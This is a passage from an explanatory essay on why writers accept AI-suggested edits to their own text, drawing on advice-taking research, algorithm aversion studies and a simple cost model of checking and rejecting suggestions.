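# Why people accept AI-suggested edits to their own writing: deference, self-doubt and the cost of rejecting a suggestion

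## What a suggested edit is, and when accepting one is over-reliance

A suggested edit is a specific change that software proposes to text a person has already written, which the person can accept, reject or alter. Spelling checkers have proposed such changes for decades. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have extended them to wording, tone, structure and argument. Writers now see them in word processors, email and chat windows. Researchers in education, psychology and human-computer interaction study why writers accept these suggestions and when they should reject them.

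Take an invented sentence from somebody's account of a meeting:

> The comittee mostly agreed with the plan, but it took us a good long while to get there.

Suppose a writer drafts the sentence "The comittee mostly agreed with the plan, but it took us a good long while to get there." A tool suggests correcting "comittee" to "committee", replacing "it took us a good long while to get there" with "only after lengthy discussion", and tightening "mostly agreed with" to "approved". If the writer accepts all three edits, the sentence becomes "The committee approved the plan, but only after lengthy discussion." The new version is shorter and smoother, but it is false because the committee never approved the plan, although most members liked it.

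The spelling is a matter of correctness and can be checked in a dictionary. "Lengthy discussion" is a matter of taste. Some readers will prefer it, the writer may prefer the chattier version, and no authority can decide between them. "Approved" is a matter of meaning. There is a right answer, but it isn't in the text, so only someone who knows what happened at the meeting can see that the edit is wrong. The tool doesn't have that information, and neither would a teacher reading over the writer's shoulder.

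An edit can be of more than one kind. "Lengthy discussion" also drops the word "us", which showed that the writer sat on the committee. Small losses like this are common, and *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) lists colloquialisms, anecdotes and examples among the things that language models often remove when they edit. Edits that are matters of taste also follow a pattern. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tracked 13 features of wording in personal narratives that language models had revised, and found that the revisions moved the texts in a common direction. This included changes in how narrators position themselves toward their own experience. So a writer who leaves questions of taste to the tool is probably drifting toward one particular style, whichever tool it is.

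### The forms a suggestion takes

The oldest form of suggested edit is the underlined correction. Grammarly, a writing assistant, underlines a passage and shows its suggestion at the side of the screen. Clicking Accept makes the change, Dismiss ignores it, and Learn more opens an explanation. A writer who agrees that something is wrong but dislikes the suggested fix edits the sentence by hand. If the writer does nothing, the original wording stays.

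Inline completions, by contrast, offer new text at the cursor while the person is still writing. In Google Docs, the writer presses Tab or the right arrow to accept a completion and keeps typing to reject it, according to Google's *Use Smart Compose and Smart Reply*. To change a completion, the writer usually has to accept it and then edit it. Gmail offers completions by default, according to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, so many people see them without having asked for them. Strictly speaking, a completion is not a suggested edit, because the writer has no wording of their own yet to compare it with. This distinction matters when reading the research, because much of it studied completions.

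Tracked changes show the old and new wording side by side. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offers an add-in for Microsoft Word with a mode that shows the original text as a deletion and Claude's text as an insertion. The writer accepts or rejects each change in Word's ordinary review pane, and can also retype it. Anthropic instructs users to review every edit before accepting it.

With Grammarly's underlines, the text stays the same unless the writer accepts a suggestion, but Microsoft's Copilot can change it without waiting for approval. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* warns that Copilot edits the document directly, so rejecting a change means undoing it or going back to an earlier version. The changes appear as tracked revisions only if the writer has switched on Track Changes; with tracking off, a writer who does nothing has accepted them all. In shared documents, Copilot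 previews its changes in the chat and waits for confirmation when it draws on the user's organisational data. Microsoft has since begun testing word-by-word tracking in a preview version for Windows, as The Decoder's *Microsoft Copilot in Word can now track changes and manage comments* reported.

People also get suggested edits by pasting a draft into a chat window and asking for improvements. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) report that commercial assistants typically respond with a long itemised list of revisions, then ask a single question about whether to apply them all. Saying yes takes one click or one word. Accepting only some requires a judgement and an action for each item, and altering one requires another message or some retyping. In the committee example, a single yes would accept "approved" along with the spelling changes.

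### What counts as relying too much

Relying on a tool means acting on its output, which for suggested edits means accepting them. Over-reliance means accepting suggestions that the writer should have rejected, so identifying it requires a stated standard, such as correctness or the writer's own aims. Appropriate reliance means accepting good suggestions and rejecting bad ones. Tao and colleagues take this definition from research on how people make decisions with AI, and conclude that the goal is selective reliance rather than less reliance.

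The overall acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of over-reliance. If four of eight suggestions are sound and four are flawed, a writer who accepts only the sound ones and a writer who accepts only the flawed ones both have an acceptance rate of 50%. To distinguish these writers, a researcher needs to measure the share of sound suggestions accepted and the share of flawed ones accepted. The gap between the two shows how well a writer can tell sound suggestions from flawed ones. A writer who rejects everything scores zero on both measures, avoiding over-reliance but leaving in errors that the sound suggestions would have fixed.

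Over-reliance also differs from deference, which means accepting a suggestion because the tool presumably knows better. Accepting a suggestion is over-reliance only if it was a mistake, whatever the writer's reason. A writer can accept "committee" on trust and be right. A writer can also weigh "approved" carefully, decide that it reads better, and be wrong without having deferred.

Over-reliance is easy to measure when suggestions are right or wrong. Welzel and Vincent (2026) point out in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* that most research on over-reliance has given people decisions with a correct option and an incorrect one, and recorded how often they followed bad advice. But wording such as "only after lengthy discussion" has no answer key to check it against.

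Welzel and Vincent measured adoption, which they distinguish from over-reliance and define as how closely a response resembles an AI suggestion in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment. They asked 47 people to write about a short story, with an AI suggestion on the screen for some of the tasks. They also compared the responses of people who had seen no suggestion with the same AI text, because two people answering the same question about the same story will overlap anyway. The method can detect influence that the writer never noticed, but it can't show whether that influence was bad. Welzel and Vincent accept that resembling a high-quality suggestion may sometimes be a benefit.

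### Standards that stand in for an answer key

Researchers need a standard to judge whether a writer accepted too much. One way to set one is to plant flaws, as Tao and colleagues did in a classroom trial that mixed four flawed suggestions with four sound ones. Because the researchers know which suggestions are flawed, they can count the writer's mistakes. This works best for errors of fact, logic or relevance, since planting a flaw of taste requires first deciding whose taste to use as the standard.

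The writer's stated aims are a more natural standard for style. If someone wants to sound informal, an edit that makes them sound formal is a bad edit for them, however well it reads. Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, interviewed 15 writers and found that those who care mostly about content, such as academics, wanted to own the planning of a text, while those who care about form, such as creative writers, wanted control over putting ideas into sentences and revising them. An academic might lose nothing by accepting "lengthy discussion", while a novelist might reasonably see the same edit as an intrusion. Fifteen interviews can't establish how common each attitude is, but they do show that accepting the same edit could be over-reliance for one person and sensible delegation for another. This standard is hard to apply because people often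 discover their aims only while revising, perhaps even from the suggestion itself.

Outside readers avoid that problem because they can judge the text without having to ask what the writer intended. *CoWriter* (2026) tested a system that guides a person through writing a whole document. The authors, human annotators and language models acting as evaluators all preferred the documents written with the system to those written with a strong alternative. Such co-authoring is a looser arrangement than accepting or rejecting single edits. Agreement between the judges is reassuring, but they won't always agree. Outside readers would very likely prefer "The committee approved the plan" to the original, because they weren't at the meeting and don't know what happened.

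The remaining way to judge over-reliance is by what the writer feels afterwards, either regret about a particular change or a weaker sense of ownership, the feeling of being the author of the text. Unlike outside ratings, these measures reflect the writer's own view, but they are imprecise. Writers can only regret changes they notice, and the edits most worth regretting may be the ones they missed. Ownership is a feeling about a whole text, and it could fall after twenty edits that were all improvements.

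The writer's aims seem the most defensible of these standards for judging edits of taste, because the text goes out under the writer's name. Edits that affect meaning can only be judged against what the writer wanted to say. But information about what writers aimed for and meant is also the hardest to collect at scale. A figure for over-reliance measured against planted errors can't simply be compared with one based on regret.

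### How common the practice is

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI and elsewhere, used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 by what people asked for. Writing made up 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of writing messages were requests to modify existing text, according to the HBS AI Institute's summary, *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*.

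The two-thirds figure overstates how often people ask for edits to their own writing. The category includes translation and summaries, and the text is not always the user's own. David Deming, the study's Harvard co-author, gave the Harvard Gazette (2025) the examples of critiquing op-eds and cutting 1,000 words down to 800. Requests to edit or critique supplied text made up 10.6% of all messages, while writing as a whole made up 28.1%, so they were a little under four in ten writing messages. At the 2.5 billion daily messages given in the title of United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, that would still be roughly 265 million messages a day, not counting Grammarly, Word and every other tool.

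Usage has grown since. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and writing remains among the leading uses. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, shows that writing is more common in work messages than in others. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that about a third of Claude conversations produced a written deliverable such as a document or a presentation. Anthropic classified conversations by their output, so a polished draft and a report written from scratch can fall into the same category. The 2025 breakdown is more informative about editing, but it counts requests, and people who request edits may not accept them.

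### Older models in the studies

Most of the research used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Reza and colleagues reviewed 109 papers on writing with AI, all from 2018 to 2024. CoAuthor, a large dataset that Welzel and Vincent discuss, contains writing sessions with GPT-3, a model from 2020. Tao and colleagues published in 2026 but used GPT-4.1, partly because it was cheap enough for a large class.

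When a better model makes fewer flawed suggestions, accepting one is less often a mistake, even if writers behave exactly as before. Suppose a writer accepts 90% of sound suggestions and 60% of flawed ones. If half of the suggestions are flawed, as in the classroom trial, the writer accepts 45 sound ones and 30 flawed ones out of every 100, so 40% of the acceptances are mistakes. If only one suggestion in twenty is flawed, about 3% are. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any writer who accepts some of each. Experiments with planted flaws can therefore help us learn something about how well people tell sound suggestions from flawed ones, but very little about how often they accept flawed ones on an ordinary day with a current tool. Even what we learn about people's ability to tell them apart may become outdated, since a stronger model's remaining mistakes are probably harder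 to spot.

Better models also help with meaning, to some extent. A good enough model might distinguish "mostly agreed" from "approved" and leave the phrase alone or prompt the writer to clarify. It is less clear what would make a model better at editing "a good long while". The model could predict very accurately which version most readers prefer, and the writer could fully believe the prediction and still want to keep the sentence.

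## Theory: how people weigh advice against their own judgement

Psychologists studied how people take advice long before language models could edit prose. They mostly asked for numbers, because a number shows exactly how far somebody has moved. In the standard experiment, a person makes a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final estimate, which can be the same as the first. Researchers then calculate the weight on advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moved:

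> weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives a sample question about the year the Suez Canal opened. A student has guessed 1905 and learns that an adviser guessed 1830. If the student settles on 1885, they have moved 20 of the 75 years towards the adviser's guess, so the weight on advice is (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905), or 0.27. A weight of 0 means ignoring the adviser, and a weight of 1 means adopting the adviser's answer. The canal opened in 1869, so going halfway would have brought the student within two years of the correct answer.

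### Why people favour their own view

Yaniv put 15 questions of this kind to 30 students, who earned a bonus for accurate final answers. A computer picked the advice at random from other students' estimates. The advisers were about as accurate on average as the people they advised, so it would have made sense to give both estimates similar weight. But the average weight on advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. Even this modest movement towards the advice cut the average error from 56 years to 45.

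*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) had already reported the same tendency and called it egocentric discounting. The usual explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. A student who guessed 1905 may half remember a photograph of steamships in the canal, but sees no reason behind the adviser's guess of 1830. The more accurate half of Yaniv's students gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less accurate half gave it 0.33, which fits this explanation if better-informed students could think of more support for their own answers. People may also believe they are better judges than others. Neither explanation seems sufficient on its own.

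How much weight people give advice depends on how good they think the adviser is. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice and 0.37 when it was neutral. It rose to 0.48 when the description suggested good advice, still slightly below the 0.5 that would mean people weighed the advice and their own judgement equally.

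The weight people give to advice also depends on how far it is from their own opinion. In another of Yaniv's experiments, well-informed students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own estimate and 0.17 to advice far from it. If the same is true of prose, a confident writer should resist a rewritten paragraph more than a replaced word.

### Advice from algorithms

The advisers in Yaniv's experiments were people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied how people choose between human judgement and a statistical model. Participants forecast how well business students had done on their course, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Before the forecasts that counted, some participants saw the model's forecasts with the correct answers, some saw human forecasts with the correct answers, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose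 whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. In most of the studies, that person was the participant.

Human forecasts had more error than the model's in all five studies, by 15–29% for the students and 90–97% for the airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even though 83% of those who saw both kinds of forecast saw the model do better. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was about 2.5 among people who had seen it perform and a little over 3 among those who hadn't. Seeing human mistakes did not consistently lower confidence in humans, although those mistakes were larger.

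Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people trusted identical advice more when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than from other people. Many had taken the earlier findings to mean that the public distrusts algorithms in general. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged people's guesses. Logg and colleagues repeated the comparison with forecasts of songs' chart positions and of how attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another.

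| Task | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on advice from "other people" |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting song rankings | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Forecasting romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |

People also discounted the algorithm's advice, but less. Logg and colleagues also ran an all-or-nothing version, in which participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

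The two sets of results are compatible. Logg's participants had no information about the algorithm's past performance, and Dietvorst's participants who hadn't seen the model perform also tended to prefer it or were indifferent. Algorithm aversion in these experiments is a reaction to watching an algorithm make mistakes, and people who haven't seen those mistakes are fairly willing to follow its advice.

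### Matters of taste

Wording such as "a good long while" has no right answer, unlike a date or a passenger number. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Lehmann and Bos found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. The research included four online laboratory studies with more than 1,400 people and two online field studies with more than 56,000. The same researchers explain in *Let the Machine Decide* (2019) that consumers often expect algorithms to do worse at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion.

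The way a task is described can change how subjective it seems. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a summary of the research, describes a test of two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. More people clicked on the advertisement that presented objective, quantifiable data as the best way to choose a partner. Writers might similarly accept more edits of taste if a tool describes them as improvements in clarity, since that makes them sound like corrections.

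Longoni and Cian (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts*, found a similar divide in product recommendations. People preferred AI recommenders when practical qualities mattered most and resisted them when enjoyment did. Even for practical qualities, they preferred human recommenders when the recommendation had to match their unique preferences. The divide disappeared when a human and an AI made the decision together. Which of these results applies to editing is unclear, because a writer with a distinctive voice has unique preferences to match but also shares the decision with the tool when approving each change.

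Other evidence suggests that people do not generally distrust algorithmic advice on matters of opinion. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and found that they did not systematically favour the human answers. Bailey and colleagues found that when the adviser was described neutrally, people took more advice on subjective or uncertain estimates than on objective ones. However, the "subjective or uncertain" category includes stock forecasts, which are uncertain but not matters of taste.

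Much of the disagreement probably comes from confusing forecasts of what other people will like with choices about what one likes oneself. Logg's participants were making forecasts, which can be right or wrong. The edit to "lengthy discussion" can call for a forecast or a personal choice. A writer who wonders which version readers will prefer might reasonably think that a language model is good at predicting this, but has much less reason to defer on which version sounds like them. So we should expect people who write mainly to satisfy somebody else, such as an examiner or an employer, to defer more.

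### Why writers might accept more than these experiments suggest

People typically move only about a third of the way towards advice, yet writers seem to accept suggested edits readily. One difference is that people usually accept or reject an edit whole. A writer offered "lengthy discussion" in place of "a good long while" can look for another wording, but can't move a set fraction of the way between the two. When the advice is a number, people can choose a value in between, and they often do. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 experiments and found that compromise was the most common response overall, while people adopted advice outright fairly rarely.

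Removing the option to compromise would not by itself produce high acceptance. In Yaniv's first experiment, 58% of final answers stayed close to the student's own estimate, 22% ended up close to the advice and 20% landed around the middle. If those students had been forced to choose whichever estimate was nearer to their final answer, with the middle group splitting evenly, they would have taken the advice 32% of the time. An all-or-nothing choice magnifies any existing preference. Somebody who thinks the tool's wording is slightly better would move a little past halfway towards it if wording were a number, but with an edit they accept all of it. Something else must make writers lean towards the tool's wording in the first place.

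One possible explanation is that the writer often asked for the advice. People who paste a draft into a chat window have already decided that it could be better and that the tool might help. In *Advice taking vs. combining opinions*, Milyavsky and Gvili showed in six experiments with 3,411 people that participants gave the same estimates more weight when they were presented as advice than as other people's opinions. Presenting them as advice also made the source seem more willing to help. But Bailey and colleagues recorded whether each experiment imposed its advice or made it optional, and found that only perceived quality independently predicted the overall weight people gave to advice. I therefore expect asking to matter mostly because of the beliefs that lead people to ask.

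Writers who doubt their drafts are more likely to request edits, and they would probably accept more edits even if they hadn't requested them. Requesting edits also can't explain why people accept Grammarly's underlined corrections, which appear automatically.

A more promising explanation is that writers rarely get feedback showing that a tool's stylistic edits are wrong. Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after seeing its forecasts next to the right answers. Writers never see a right answer for a phrase like "a good long while", so they can use a tool for years and, like Logg's participants, have no mistakes to hold against it. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, but a bad edit can damage the tool's reputation only if somebody recognises it as bad.

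Spelling corrections are easy to check and usually right, so they may lead writers to trust a tool's style suggestions too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) offers some support, reporting that a helpful track record made language models, but not human advisers, more persuasive. Its experiments used conversations about claims that were true or false, so the step from spelling to style remains a conjecture. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* (2021) reports that when people and their advisers tend to make the same errors, a lack of feedback distorts trust in predictable ways. If a writer and a tool both overuse stock phrases, the writer could keep accepting the tool's phrases while the tool leaves the writer's unchanged.

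Writers do get some feedback, but it comes late, and they can rarely trace it to a particular edit. A colleague may point out that the committee never approved the plan, or a friend may remark that an email doesn't sound like its author.

The remaining explanation is fluency, meaning how smoothly a text reads. An adviser's date of "1830" looks no more polished than the student's "1905", and it doesn't show whether the adviser knows any history. A suggested edit is a piece of writing, so the writer can see some of its merits directly. People usually discount advice because the adviser's reasons are hidden, and being able to judge the edit directly weakens that reason. It also creates a risk, because readers often take smooth prose as a sign that its author knows the subject. The smoothness of "The committee approved the plan" is fair evidence that the tool can write a sentence, but not evidence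 of what happened at the meeting.

The experimental evidence for fluency is weaker than the evidence for the lack of feedback. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compared advice from language models with highly upvoted replies on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. People preferred the models' advice, even though they could more easily tell that it was AI-written. They may have preferred it partly for its polish, but the advice may also have been better.

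In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed with an adviser how much money to give to charity. They judged language models to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, yet donations did not differ between the groups, or from those of people who had received no advice. A good impression of an adviser therefore doesn't always change what people do. This result may not carry over to writing edits, because donating costs money, while accepting a smoother sentence usually feels like no loss. A direct test would keep the content of an edit the same and vary only how well it reads.

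### The confidence-gap hypothesis

In several of these explanations, writers accept edits because they trust the tool more or themselves less. The confidence-gap hypothesis combines the two. For any suggested edit, let T be the writer's confidence in the tool's version and S their confidence in their own, both on the same scale. According to the hypothesis, the probability of accepting the edit rises with T − S. In its strict form, only the difference matters, so raising T by one point has the same effect as lowering S by one point.

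Research on automation from the 1990s found that people weigh their confidence in a system against their confidence in themselves. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) traces the idea to this research and reports experiments that measure both kinds of confidence in a text-based planning task.

Logg's all-or-nothing experiment fits the hypothesis well. Participants rated their confidence in each estimate on a short scale. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, and the average rating was 3.80 for the algorithm and 2.53 for the person, a gap of 1.27. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66% chose the algorithm, and the ratings were 3.72 and 2.86, a gap of 0.86. Confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in both groups, so the gap was smaller mostly because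 people had more confidence in their own estimates than in a stranger's.

Dietvorst and colleagues come closer to showing cause and effect, because in one study they randomly assigned some participants to an easier payment rule, which rewarded forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth. These participants were more confident in their own forecasts than the others (3.20 against 2.67 out of 5), while both groups had about the same confidence in the model. Fewer participants under the easier rule chose the model, and their higher self-confidence statistically accounted for the difference.

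The same research also shows where the strict form fails. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, so confidence in the model apparently has to be higher by some margin before people switch. People who had seen the model make mistakes avoided it more than their confidence ratings could explain. Colombatto and colleagues cite work suggesting that self-confidence may influence reliance more than confidence in the AI does. A looser version, in which both kinds of confidence matter but not necessarily equally, is easier to defend.

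A writer with a large gap may still be right to accept an edit. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are You Really Sure?* that overconfident people may dismiss correct AI recommendations and underconfident people may follow wrong ones. A writer with low self-confidence is therefore likely to accept more edits, both sound and flawed. Writers can tell the two apart only if their confidence varies from edit to edit. On a scale from 1 to 7, the person who wrote about the committee might rate the tool at 7 and themselves at 3 on spelling, a gap of 4, but the tool at 2 and themselves at 7 on what the committee decided, a gap of −5. That writer accepts "committee" and rejects "approved". Another writer, who rates the tool at 6 and themselves at 3 on everything, has a gap of 3 for every edit and will probably accept them all.

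The hypothesis predicts that novices who know they are novices will accept both sound and flawed edits at a high rate. Acceptance depends on how confident writers feel, so a poor writer who thinks highly of their own prose should reject a lot of good advice. Yaniv's less accurate students gave advice more weight, which suggests that people have at least some idea of how much they know.

Experts are likely to accept fewer edits, including fewer good ones. Logg and colleagues found a similar pattern in forecasting when they compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. But a writer can be an expert in the subject without being an expert in prose. A chemist who dislikes writing, for example, will probably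 accept edits to the wording but resist changes to the chemistry.

Second-language writers are an especially useful test because they may know their subject thoroughly and still doubt their phrasing. They should accept more edits to wording than equally skilled first-language writers, but no more edits that they recognise as changing the meaning. They may not always recognise such edits, however. A writer who isn't sure how "mostly agreed with" differs from "approved" may treat a change from one to the other as a correction to their English and trust the tool, even though it alters a fact on which they would trust their own judgement.

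The hypothesis would be less plausible if researchers measured writers' confidence in the tool and in themselves and found that acceptance was unrelated to the gap between the two, or if raising writers' self-confidence did not change how many edits they accepted. It would be incomplete if making edits easier to reject led writers to accept fewer of them without changing either kind of confidence.

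## Theory: what it costs to reject a suggestion

A writer can prefer their own wording and still accept the tool's, because rejecting a suggestion takes effort. Suppose someone writing about a committee uses the phrase "a good long while", and the tool suggests "lengthy discussion" instead. To reject the edit on its merits, the writer has to reread both versions and decide which is better. Making that comparison takes effort, called the checking cost, even if the writer ends up accepting the edit.

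A writer who decides against the edit also faces a rejection cost. They may have to click Dismiss, undo a change or type another message. If they agree that "a good long while" is too chatty but dislike the replacement, they have to think of a third wording. They may feel uncomfortable refusing help they asked for. And if the tool was right, they may later regret the decision or be blamed for it.

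These costs are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. A more prominent Dismiss button makes a suggestion easier to reject, but it doesn't help anyone notice that "approved" is false.

### Checking, clicking and finding another wording

People check an AI's answers less when checking is harder. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted more wrong answers when the AI's explanations were harder to follow, and fewer when a correct answer paid more. The researchers argue that over-reliance is often a strategic choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the gain from being right.

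Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a cost similar to that of finding another wording. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some could reject a figure with one click, while others also had to enter the correct figure. Those who had to enter a figure made fewer corrections. They let more wrong figures stand but rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was about the same (68%, against 66% for the others). So making rejection take more effort can lead people to accept more suggestions without making their decisions less accurate overall.

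Finding a better phrase is probably harder than finding a number in a table. But a writer who rejects an edit can keep the original wording, whereas Beck's participants had no original answer to go back to. The effort of finding another wording should therefore matter most when the writer dislikes both versions.

The ease of accepting may matter too. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts labelling medical text could accept a suggested label with one click. The median user accepted 17% of the wrong suggestions, but one user accepted 8% and another 58%. Ten users accepted the label "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. The researchers suggest that one-click acceptance might explain the large differences between users. But every user had the same one-click option, so it can't be the whole explanation.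 It probably makes accepting easier for people who are already inclined to accept.

Extra clicks alone probably don't explain much of what writers do, since Tao and colleagues found that letting students accept or reject each suggestion separately did not reduce wholesale acceptance.

### What happens if the writer does nothing

A default is what a person gets by doing nothing, and people often stay with it even when changing it is easy. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their status as organ donors. The share who chose to be donors was 42% when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when people had to choose without a default.

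Changing the default took one click, so effort explains little of that difference. People may treat a default as a recommendation, or as something they already have and would lose by switching. The 79% figure shows that a default can keep people from choosing an option that most of them would otherwise choose.

By default, Grammarly's underlines leave the writer's wording in place, while Copilot's direct edits replace it with the tool's. A chatbot that returns a complete rewritten draft has a similar effect to Copilot's edits, because a writer who copies the draft gets every change and has to go back to the old one to recover a phrase. Some writers describe the tool's suggestions as their default.

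We should therefore expect a writer to end up with more of the suggested edits after pasting a draft into a chat window than after working through underlined suggestions, even if their opinion of each edit is the same. However, editing prose is very different from organ donation, and the size of the effect could be very different too.

### A simple model of when to check

Some arithmetic shows how these costs interact. The model here is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an edit is better than the original with probability p, in which case accepting it gains the writer g. Otherwise accepting it does harm L. Checking costs c and always gives the right answer. Rejecting costs r. The writer can then expect:

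> accepting without checking: pg − (1 − p)L
>
> checking first: pg − (1 − p)r − c
>
> rejecting without checking: −r

A writer who checks first accepts every good edit, so they still gain pg. They avoid the harm L, but they pay c every time and r whenever the edit is bad. Comparing the first two lines, accepting without checking is better when

> L < r + c/(1 − p)

Let c be 1 and r be 0.2. If the tool's edit is better 80% of the time, the threshold is 0.2 + 1/0.2, or 5.2, and the writer should check any edit that could do more harm than that. If the edit is better 95% of the time, the threshold rises to 20.2, so it is reasonable to leave more edits unchecked.

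Now take an edit such as "approved", which could do a lot of harm, and suppose that L is 15 and g is 2.

| Choice | Edit is better 80% of the time | Edit is better 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without checking | −1.40 | 1.15 |
| Check first | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Reject without checking | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The writer checks every edit from the weaker tool and catches all 20 bad ones in every 100. They accept every edit from the stronger tool without checking, so five bad ones in every 100 get through. The finished text contains more bad edits with the stronger tool, even though that tool proposed fewer. The writer is still better off because they save the effort of checking 100 edits. So a sensible policy can produce individual cases of over-reliance, and finding a few doesn't show that the policy was wrong.

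When the tool is good, the checking cost c matters much more than the rejection cost r. If 95% of suggestions are good, raising r by 1 raises the threshold by 1, while raising c by 1 raises it by 20. But the rejection cost matters for small edits. If "lengthy discussion" does only 0.1 of harm and the rejection cost is 0.2, a writer who has checked the edit and knows it is slightly worse should still accept it. This is probably true of many edits that are matters of taste.

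### Does behaviour fit the model?

There is some evidence that people look more closely at AI output when mistakes would be more serious. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to analyse 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. People mostly used the output unmodified in 21% of conversations about tasks with no lasting consequences, but in 13% of those about high-stakes tasks. Reworking the output was the most common response at every level of stakes.

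People rejected the AI's output outright in only 1–2% of conversations, whatever the stakes. This doesn't mean they accepted the rest, since reworking a draft lets a person drop the parts they dislike without rejecting all of it. The study also covered every kind of task and didn't record what people changed after leaving the chat, so it doesn't show how often writers reject single edits.

A field experiment on hiring supports the prediction that people check a better tool less. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each, and gave some of them AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the résumés, and were less accurate, than those with the worse AI. In the simple model, writers check less but still gain from a better tool, whereas these recruiters apparently relaxed more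 than the AI's quality justified.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a more detailed model, in which people find more errors the longer they check. A better AI makes fewer errors, but a well-informed worker then checks for less time and misses a larger fraction of them. These two effects cancel out, so the share of finished work that contains a missed error stays the same until errors are so rare that checking takes more time than it saves, and falls only after that. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with if missed, so checking saves time overall only while the error rate is above about 0.85%.

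In the simple model, by contrast, a better tool can make the finished text worse, because the writer either checks an edit perfectly or doesn't check it at all. Real writers skim, so their behavior probably falls somewhere between the two models. Both models suggest that making edits quicker to check may improve the text more than making the edits modestly better.

### What the model leaves out

Checking is never perfect, and it may get worse as tools get better. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of human supervision of AI, notes that inspectors disproportionately miss rare errors. It also cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that keeping supervisors vigilant requires higher pay as AI becomes more accurate. A writer who has approved forty harmless edits in a row may read a harmful one without noticing the problem.

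The model also assumes that the writer knows p. To be 95% confident that fewer than one edit in twenty is bad, a writer would need to check 59 edits and find none bad. Few people will do this, and for edits of taste it isn't clear what would count as bad. The 59 would also have to be typical of later edits, since a tool that never misspells a word can still misstate what a committee decided.

A more serious omission is harm that builds up across edits. One replaced phrase makes almost no difference to a writer's voice, but fifty might make the text unrecognisable. Suppose that accepting n edits does 0.01n² of harm. The first edit does 0.01, far less than the 0.2 cost of rejecting it. The eleventh adds 0.21, so by then rejecting is worthwhile. All fifty together do 25 of harm, while rejecting them all would cost 10. A writer who judges each edit as if it were the only one will accept all fifty,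 because each decision looks right at the time, and there is no obvious moment when they would notice the total.

### How self-doubt enters

The probability p that an edit is better than what the writer wrote depends on the writer as well as the tool. With the same tool, p is higher for a poor writer than for a good one, so a poor writer who checks edits less may be acting reasonably.

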